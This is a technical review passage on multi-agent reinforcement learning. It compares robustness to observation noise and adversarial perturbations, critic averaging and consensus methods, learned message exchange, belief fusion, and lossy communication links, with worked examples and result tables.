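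Zhao and colleagues tested such faults in *Exploiting Local Observations for Robust Robot Learning*, where a robot has to bring the tip of its arm to a target point. They trained three control setups in a simulator: a single controller, a pair of controllers for the base and arm with full views, and a similar pair with local views. They then tested all three on a real robot with three targets.

When everything worked, the single controller came closest to the targets, and the pair with local views was nearly as good. With the arm disabled, the pair with local views came closest, while the pair that observed everything moved away from the target in all three trials. When the disabled arm also started in an unfamiliar position, the pair with local views again did best, and the single controller sometimes failed to settle. In a second simulator, with ten trials per target, only the pair with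 local views succeeded consistently when the arm was disabled and started in an unfamiliar position.

When an arm is disabled, the base receives accurate readings that are unlike any from training, so the experiment tests how well the robot handles unfamiliar inputs, not random sensor error. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no principled way to decide which inputs each agent should receive.

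Agents can perform almost as well when their views are restricted. In Simple Spread, where agents cover landmarks, MAPPO agents that observed their two nearest neighbours did about as well as agents that observed eight. In a pursuit task, shortening the agents' range of view also made little difference.

The paper adds a theoretical argument for networks of agents in which each agent's state depends only on its neighbours and each agent acts on its own state. A disturbance more than κ links away takes more than κ steps to affect an agent, and rewards are discounted by a factor γ at each step. The disturbance can therefore change the agent's expected return by at most a fraction γ^(κ+1) of the largest possible return. This is a weak guarantee, since the limit is 94% for γ = 0.99 and κ = 5. It also covers only a single disturbance at the start, while a faulty sensor keeps producing errors.

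### Random noise and worst-case noise

Noise injection needs only the agent's own readings, but the designer has to guess what the noise will be like. The alternative is to train against the most harmful errors within some limit. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) model this problem for a single agent in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. An adversary sees the true state and chooses a false one nearby for the agent to observe, but the environment still changes according to the true state. Their follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), notes that the same model can describe natural sensor noise.

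Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, extend the model to teams by giving every agent its own adversary. If the adversaries follow a fixed rule, such as adding random noise, the problem is an ordinary Dec-POMDP. Han and colleagues prove that if the adversaries instead respond to the agents' policies, there may be no policy that is best in every state.

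Han and colleagues give an example with two states. In one, two agents earn a reward by choosing the same action, and in the other by choosing different actions. If the adversaries can make either state look like the other, the agents can't tell which rule applies, so a policy that guarantees success in one state fails in the other. They therefore look for the policy with the best worst-case return, averaged over the possible starting states.

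Preparing for the worst case can make agents too cautious about ordinary noise. In the signal game, an adversary that can change any signal makes the signals worthless, so the best score the agents can guarantee is 0.5, by always naming the same side. If the errors are random and the signals are right 85% of the time, the agents could score 0.7225 by following the signals.

Han and colleagues' method, RMA3C, gives each agent one network that chooses its actions and another that chooses the errors in its observations. Training adjusts the first to raise the team's return and the second to lower it. RMA3C makes agents more robust when they act alone, but agents that must also train alone cannot use it, because training requires a shared critic that receives the true state and all the actions.

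These are the average returns when three agents have to cover three landmarks without colliding. The random noise has a standard deviation of about 0.5 and never exceeds 1, which is also the limit for the adversaries. M3DDPG is a version of MADDPG that prepares agents for harmful actions by their teammates.

| Method | No noise | Random noise | Worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | −388.59 | −487.67 | −537.56 |
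| M3DDPG | −390.94 | −478.96 | −515.85 |
| MAPPO | −381.70 | −523.83 | −572.39 |
| RMA3C | not given | −390.20 | −400.82 |

The other methods appear to have trained with the same kind of noise as in the test. If so, worst-case training prepared agents for random noise better than training on random noise did. Han and colleagues don't give RMA3C's return without noise, but it is probably no worse than its −390.20 with noise. Worst-case training would then lower the noiseless return only slightly in this task, since the best noiseless return was MAPPO's −381.70.

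The worst-case test favours RMA3C, because the adversaries come from its own training. New adversaries trained against its finished policies might find weaknesses that the old ones missed. Its advantage under worst-case noise also shrank in a larger team, from returns 22% less negative than the best alternative's with three agents to only 1.4% less negative with six.

Han and colleagues gave RMA3C's agents no memory, partly to save computation and partly because memory may not help against an adversary. If the adversary makes every state look the same, a longer history contains no more information than a single reading. That reason doesn't apply to most random noise, which leaves some information in each reading.

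### Making the policy smoother

Agents can also prepare for harmful errors without a shared critic. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, penalise a policy for changing its actions sharply when its observation changes slightly. Their method, ERNIE, adds this penalty to each agent's training:

R(o) = max D( π(o + δ), π(o) ), over all errors δ no larger than ε,

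where D measures the difference between the policy's outputs with and without the error. The agent finds a harmful δ by repeatedly changing its own observation in the direction that most changes its output. This penalty requires only the agent's own policy and observations, so an independent learner could use it. Bukharin and colleagues, however, tested it mainly on methods that train centrally.

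They also prove a limit on the damage. Suppose the policy is smooth enough that an error of size ε changes its action probabilities by at most Lε in total, and each reward is between −1 and 1. Errors of at most that size then change the expected return by no more than

2Lε / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99, this limit is 20,000 times Lε. Returns can't differ by more than 200 in any case, so the theorem is useful only if Lε is below 0.01. It supports the idea that smoother policies are safer, but guarantees little in long tasks. It also doesn't strictly cover Gaussian errors, because they have no maximum size.

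Bukharin and colleagues trained four agents to control traffic lights on a two-by-two grid in normal conditions, then tested them with noisy observations, different car speeds and other changes. They compared ERNIE with a version whose penalty used random Gaussian errors instead of harmful ones. The Gaussian version did well when the test added Gaussian noise but poorly when the cars' speed changed. ERNIE's returns were steadier across the changes.

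ERNIE helped mainly by preventing bad training runs. Over ten runs, the best policies from all the methods performed about equally well, but ERNIE's worst policies were much better than the worst from the other methods. This matters to an operator who can train a team only once or twice.

Searching for harmful errors can make training unstable, because a small change in the policy can change which error is worst. ERNIE reduces this problem by calculating how the worst error will change with the policy and including that effect in the update. Removing this step made the agents perform worse in both traffic tests where the researchers tried it.

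### The cost without noise, and noise of other kinds

Training for noise doesn't always hurt performance when there is none. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* trains teams to do well even if the environment behaves in the worst possible way a fraction ρ of the time. In several tasks, this also improved returns in the original environment. The paper suggests that robust training reduces errors that arise because agents see only part of the environment and act separately.

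In StarCraft battles where the noise in enemies' observed positions had a standard deviation of 0.75, robust versions of VDN and QMIX improved on the ordinary ones when ρ was small, but became too cautious and did worse when ρ was large. Both methods train centrally, so the result may not hold for independent learners.

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the adversary's choices partly random, so that agents train on a wider range of errors. In StarCraft and driving tasks, these agents coped with several kinds of disturbed observations and still performed well when observations were undisturbed.

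Robustness to one kind of disturbance doesn't carry over equally well to every other kind. Li and colleagues tested agents whose observations contained Gaussian noise, errors chosen to do immediate harm, or errors chosen by a trained attacker. Policies that handled one of these well tended to handle the others well too. But robustness to observation errors was much less closely related to robustness to disturbed actions or changes in the environment, so a team that copes with noisy sensors may still fail when its motors slip.

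The same benchmark suggests two simpler remedies. Performance improved on average when the critic learned faster than the policy, and when networks used leaky ReLU units instead of ordinary ones. An ordinary ReLU unit outputs zero for any negative input, so a unit that was inactive throughout training may become active when noise changes its input. A leaky unit passes on a small part of a negative input, so training can adjust the unit beforehand. An independent learner can make both changes without joint information.

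Choosing the best training settings for each task raised robustness by 35% on average and performance without disturbance by 53%. With ERNIE, the improvements were 66% and 89%. These figures are probably too optimistic, because Li and colleagues chose the settings partly for performance under the same disturbances used to measure robustness. It would be fairer to choose settings with one kind of noise and measure performance with another.

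## Can exchanging information between agents take the place of a shared critic?

A shared critic evaluates every agent by the same standard, usually the team's future reward, using information from the whole team. Agents that learn alone lack both the common standard and the team-wide information, but they may recover part of each by exchanging messages.

Agents that exchange value estimates during training can agree on a common standard and still act alone afterwards. If they exchange observations while acting, each agent has more information for its own decisions. In the signal game, pooling the two signals raises the best possible score, which no shared critic can do.

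### Averaging critics

Suppose robots A, B and C stand in a line, so that A and C can each reach only B. Each robot's critic is a single number, the value of some situation, and all three start at 6. One round of training works as follows:

1. Each robot computes a target from its own rewards. Say the targets are 0 for A, 6 for B and 18 for C.
2. Each robot moves its critic halfway to its target, which gives 3, 6 and 12.
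3. Each robot replaces its number with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours'. A link gets the weight 1/(1 + d), where d is the number of neighbours of the better-connected robot at its ends. Both links here have weight 1/3, and the rest of the weight stays on the robot's own number. A's new value is therefore ⅔ × 3 + ⅓ × 6 = 4.

The robots can repeat the third step before they next act:

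| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After each robot's own update | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| After one exchange | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| After two exchanges | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| After five exchanges | 6.4 | 7 | 7.6 |

The numbers approach 7, the value a single critic would have learned from the average target of 8. The robots don't have to share their observations, and none of them needs the total number of robots.

With neural networks the match is no longer exact, because averaging the weights of two networks doesn't generally average their outputs. Averaging also causes errors when the robots' sensors differ in accuracy. If one cell in twenty holds an object, a reported object is real 32% of the time with a sensor that flips 10% of its readings, and 84% of the time with one that flips 1%. A critic halfway between the two robots' critics would correspond to a reliability of about 58%, which is too high for the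 robot with the noisier sensor and too low for the other.

### Agreeing on the team's value

In *Networked Agents in the Dark*, Varela, Sardinha and Melo (2025) argue that averaging critic weights is not enough when agents have partial views. Their method, DNA-MARL, also averages the agents' training targets. After an episode, each agent computes a target for every time step from its own reward and its critic's value for its next observation. The agents average these targets over several rounds of messages, and each agent then trains its critic and policy on the results. The agents also periodically average their critic and policy weights.

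The tests with actor-critic learners used five rounds of messages, and only one randomly chosen pair of agents could communicate in each round. With three agents, each round halves the expected squared disagreement, so about 3% of it remains after five rounds.

In the foraging tasks, three or four agents collect fruit on a grid, can see only two cells in each direction, and sometimes have to lift a fruit together. In Adversary, two agents protect a target from an opponent. In Spread, three agents cover landmarks, and in Tag, three agents chase a faster one. These are the best average returns during training, over ten runs:

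| Task | Shared critic | DNA-MARL | Averaging critics only | Independent learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, easy | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Foraging, medium | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Foraging, hard | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Adversary | 17.39 | 17.68 | 16.46 | 16.30 |
| Spread | −92.19 | −91.96 | −93.49 | −94.39 |
| Tag | 26.63 | 26.09 | 19.63 | 19.10 |

DNA-MARL matched the shared critic, within statistical uncertainty, in every task except easy foraging. Averaging only the critics did worse than learning independently in all three foraging tasks.

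However, the comparison changes more than the critic. The independent learners received only their own rewards, while the method with a shared critic also had the team's reward and one shared set of weights. DNA-MARL imitates the team reward by averaging targets and the shared weights by averaging policies. The comparison doesn't include an independent learner that receives the team's average reward. If such a learner did as well as DNA-MARL, the agents would have needed a common goal rather than a shared critic.

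A version based on Q-learning had weaker results. It beat independent Q-learning in foraging but did slightly worse in Adversary and Spread. When Varela and colleagues removed parts of this version, they found that its gains came from averaging the networks' weights. Averaging the targets made foraging worse, perhaps because an agent there can do well by walking to the nearest fruit.

None of these tasks has sensor noise. Averaging the targets would reduce independent errors, but it would make it harder for an agent to detect the effect of its own actions, as any shared reward does. Averaging critic weights is more promising against noise, because agents with similar sensors can pool what they have learned from many readings.

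### When agents already share a reward

Bolliger, Zauter and Ziegler (2025), in *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents*, a course project at ETH Zurich, tested consensus in a task with a shared reward. In the decentralised version of MADDPG, an agent trains on its own observations and rewards and no longer needs its teammates' observations or policies. It uses its own observation to generate an action for every member of the team, but carries out only its own. Its critic still receives the actions that all the agents took, so the critic isn't strictly local.

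The students compared this version with two others in which agents also exchanged critic weights. In one, each agent averaged its critic with its neighbours' after every update. In the other, training penalised a critic for differing from its neighbours'. They trained all versions on Simple Spread with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 agents.

Neither kind of exchange beat the version without exchange. Ordinary MADDPG reached higher final scores with two and three agents. With four and five agents, all the methods scored about the same and the decentralised ones learned faster. But no method learned an effective policy for more than three agents, so these ties are little evidence of how the methods compare.

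The exchange was also weak, since an agent gave its neighbours' critics a combined weight of only 0.001. When Bolliger and colleagues raised this to 0.05, learning slowed. Direct averaging became unstable with three agents and failed to converge with more. One possible reason is that the critics list the team's actions in a fixed order. The first action listed is the agent's own in agent 1's critic but a teammate's in agent 2's critic, so the same network weight can have different meanings in the two critics.

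Theory suggests why consensus helped in one study but not the other. When each agent has its own reward, agreeing on values leads the agents to pursue the team's goal instead of their own. Agreement doesn't change the goal of agents that all receive the same reward, though it can make their learning faster or steadier. The two studies also used different algorithms, so this explanation still needs to be tested in an experiment that varies only the reward.

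### Messages can make updates more variable

Critics can also exchange learned messages instead of weights. *Reducing Variance Caused by Communication in Decentralized Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2025) studies teams whose critics do this during training, while the policies never communicate. Agent i's critic is then Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ, m), where m stands for the messages from its teammates.

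Suppose the messages carry everything the teammates know, but the senders choose them partly at random. With exact values, averaging over the messages gives the value from a shared critic:

Q(h, a) = E[ Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ, m) | h, a ].

The average update is the same, but the random messages can only add variance. Together with the result by Lyu and colleagues on local and shared critics, this gives the order

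Var(messages) ≥ Var(joint history) ≥ Var(local history).

In the Morning Game, the variance of agent 1's update was 0.5625 with a shared critic. If random messages also shift the critic's value up or down by 1 with equal probability, the variance rises to 0.8125.

Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for messages corrupted by noise. In their proof, they first correct the values so that the noise averages out. In practice, noisy messages may also bias a critic.

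Their remedy is to subtract a baseline that depends on the agent's history and the messages it received:

b(hᵢ, m) = E[ Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ, m) S ] / E[ S ],

where the averages are over the agent's own actions and S is the squared length of ∇log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ). If a message raises the value of every action equally, the baseline rises too and the effect cancels. In the Morning Game, this reduces the variance from 0.8125 to 0.25. A second addition penalises the policy for choosing actions to which the communicating critic gives low values.

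Zhu and colleagues added both techniques to two methods with communicating critics, one of them based on independent PPO. On four StarCraft maps, both methods won more often with the additions than without them. The PPO version had the highest win rate on three maps, and a centralised method had the highest on the fourth, where one unit has to spot the enemy for ten others.

The researchers also measured how much the size of the updates varied across eight runs. On the StarCraft map with five units against six, the standard deviation was 0.0240 for MAPPO, 0.0214 for communicating PPO and 0.0046 for communicating PPO with both techniques. Communicating PPO varied more than MAPPO on only three of six maps, including two from a traffic game, so the extra variance in the theorem did not dominate in practice.

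This measure also differs from the variance in the theorem, because updates of the same size can point in different directions. The experiments left out independent PPO without messages, so they show that the techniques improve communicating critics, but not that communicating critics are better than critics that don't exchange messages.

### Choosing whose observation to share

In 2018, Kilinc and Montana tested MADDPG-M, a method in which agents exchange observations while acting. Three agents had to reach three landmarks. In half of the tasks, one agent received the true positions and the other two received false ones. Depending on the task, the informed agent was always the same, changed between episodes, or was whichever agent was nearest the centre. When it changed between episodes, a flag marked the informed agent, but the agents had to learn what the flag meant.

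Each agent outputs a number between 0 and 1 based on its own observation. The agent with the highest number sends its observation to everyone, and that observation stays in use for several steps. In the other three tasks, each agent knows the true position of only one landmark, which may belong to a teammate, so it outputs a separate number for each possible recipient.

The agents have to learn at two levels, because at first they can neither follow good directions nor recognise them. Their movement policies receive an artificial reward for approaching the landmark positions in the shared observation, even if those positions are false. Their sharing policies receive the real reward, which depends on the true landmarks, and so learn whose message should guide the agents.

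Kilinc and Montana compared the method with four others, running each five times per task:

| Method | Critics | What guides an agent's movements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | Local | Its own observation | Failed when only one agent was informed |
| MADDPG | Shared | Its own observation | Failed when only one agent was informed |
| Meta-agent | Shared | Every agent's observation | Satisfactory in the simplest task; failed when the informed agent changed within an episode |
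| DDPG with ideal sharing | Local, with the message as an input | Its own observation and the right message | Solved all the tasks |
| MADDPG-M | Shared for the sharing policies, local for movement | Its own observation and a chosen message | Close to ideal sharing |

With DDPG and MADDPG, the agents moved to the middle. Even the informed agent failed to learn, because its teammates' aimless movements made the reward too erratic. Local critics were enough once the right observation reached every agent. For these tasks, access to the right information while acting mattered more than a shared critic, but the tasks were designed to make this so. In the original version, where every agent sees all the landmarks, independent agents did about as well as centrally trained ones.

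MADDPG-M still needed centralised critics to learn whose observation to share, so it doesn't show that agents can learn this without them. In the hardest task with a single informed agent, the agents made the best sharing choice 88.82% of the time. In the hardest task with separate recipients, individual choices were right 64.23% of the time, and the full set of choices was right 28.98% of the time. The agents still completed that task.

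The meta-agent's failure shows that more information can be harder to use. It received the true positions at every step but had to learn which part of its input was reliable. Li's SIGMA averages information within groups of agents, which works better when errors are random than when most agents are wrong.

### Combining beliefs

When every sensor is partly reliable, selecting one observation wastes the others. In social learning, each agent keeps a probability for every possible state of the world and combines these probabilities with its neighbours'. Zhaikhan, Khammassi and Sayed (2025), in *Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Settings under Partially Observable Environments*, use this method to estimate the state while the agents learn to act. At each step, agent k makes two updates:

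ψₖ(s) ∝ Lₖ(ξₖ | s) μₖ(s)^(1−σ)

μₖ(s) ∝ ∏ ψⱼ(s)^cⱼₖ

In the first, the agent multiplies its old belief μₖ by the likelihood Lₖ of its new observation ξₖ in each state s, and σ makes the agent gradually forget old evidence. In the second, it takes a weighted geometric average of its own and its neighbours' beliefs, with weights cⱼₖ that add to 1. After each update, the agent rescales its probabilities so that they also add to 1.

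Suppose three robots consider the states "left" and "right" equally likely at first, and each receives a signal that is correct 70% of the time. Two signals point left and one points right, so the robots' beliefs in "left" are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3. The geometric average with equal weights is 0.57, while pooling all the evidence would give 0.7. The average understates the evidence but still favours "left", which is enough here because the robots act as if the most probable state were certain.

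An earlier result on social learning limits how often this guess is wrong. If ε measures how quickly the state changes, and the agents choose σ in proportion to 1/log(1/ε), the long-run probability of a wrong guess is at most about

κ ε log(1/ε),

where κ is a constant for the problem. When ε falls from 0.01 to 0.001, ε log(1/ε) falls from 0.046 to 0.0069. The state must therefore change slowly, since agents need several observations to notice each change.

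Zhaikhan and colleagues then bound the difference between critics trained on these guesses and critics trained on the true state. The bound is the sum, over all training steps, of the error probability times the step size. Their proof doesn't establish their conclusion that learning can come arbitrarily close to learning with the true state. The step sizes sum to a value proportional to 1/(ε log(1/ε)), which cancels the improvement in the guesses, so the bound stays finite as ε shrinks but doesn't go to zero.

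In their simulation, a row of pistons pushes a ball to the left. Each piston can tell only whether the ball is nearby. The estimated position usually matched the true one, and most errors occurred just after the ball moved. When the probability of a change was 0.125, performance was closer to that of agents that knew the position than when it was 0.25. The simulation included no independent learners, so it doesn't show how much the agents gained by communicating. The agents also averaged their critics, so they used both kinds of exchange.

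Besides a slowly changing state, the theory requires each agent to know how likely each reading is in every state. For every pair of states, at least one agent must be able to tell them apart. The sensors' errors must also be independent, and glare that misleads all the robots at once would violate that condition. The method needs a probability for every state, but 25 objects on a floor of 625 cells can be arranged in more than 10⁴⁴ ways. A team of warehouse robots would have to simplify the problem, for example by keeping a separate belief about each cell, which the theorem doesn't cover.

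### Noisy and lossy links

A message that arrives intact still contains the sender's sensor error, and the link can add errors of its own. It matters whether a faulty link loses a message or changes it. In the signal game with q = 0.85, suppose agent 1 follows its signal and sends it to agent 2. If the message arrives, agent 2 copies it. If it is lost, agent 2 can fall back on its own signal. But if the link flips the message, agent 2 can't tell. These are the best scores when agent 2 knows how often the link fails:

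| Share of messages affected | Messages lost | Messages flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 0.837 | 0.765 |
| 20% | 0.825 | 0.7225 |
| 50% | 0.786 | 0.7225 |

A link that loses half its messages is still useful, but one that flips more than 15% of them is less reliable than agent 2's own sensor. In that case agent 2 should ignore the link, and the team can still score 0.7225, the same as it can without one.

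Tests with lost messages consistently show that a team can tolerate many losses if it has a fallback. *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026) trained robots with perfect communication links, then dropped messages at random in tests with four robots. Success fell gradually as losses increased. At 95% loss, performance was poor, and only one robot completed the task in the example shown. The researchers attribute this tolerance to the robots replanning a few steps at a time, which lets them use whatever messages arrive.

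Lost messages also leave an agent to predict what its teammates are doing from old information. If each message is lost independently with probability p, a run of losses lasts 1/(1 − p) steps on average, according to *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (2026). At a loss rate of 0.9, that is ten steps, long enough for a warehouse robot to cross its teammate's whole field of view.

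*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) describes several other remedies. Agents can train with randomly dropped messages, keep recent messages in a buffer, or learn how long to wait for a late one. According to the paper, most of this work applies only to specific scenarios. In *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026) instead train agents to send messages that reduce uncertainty about future states. They report that performance stays high even when the messages are heavily compressed.

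Lost messages should do less harm when agents exchange information during training, because a missed round only delays agreement. DNA-MARL performed nearly as well as a shared critic with one working link per round, and its agents needed no links after training.
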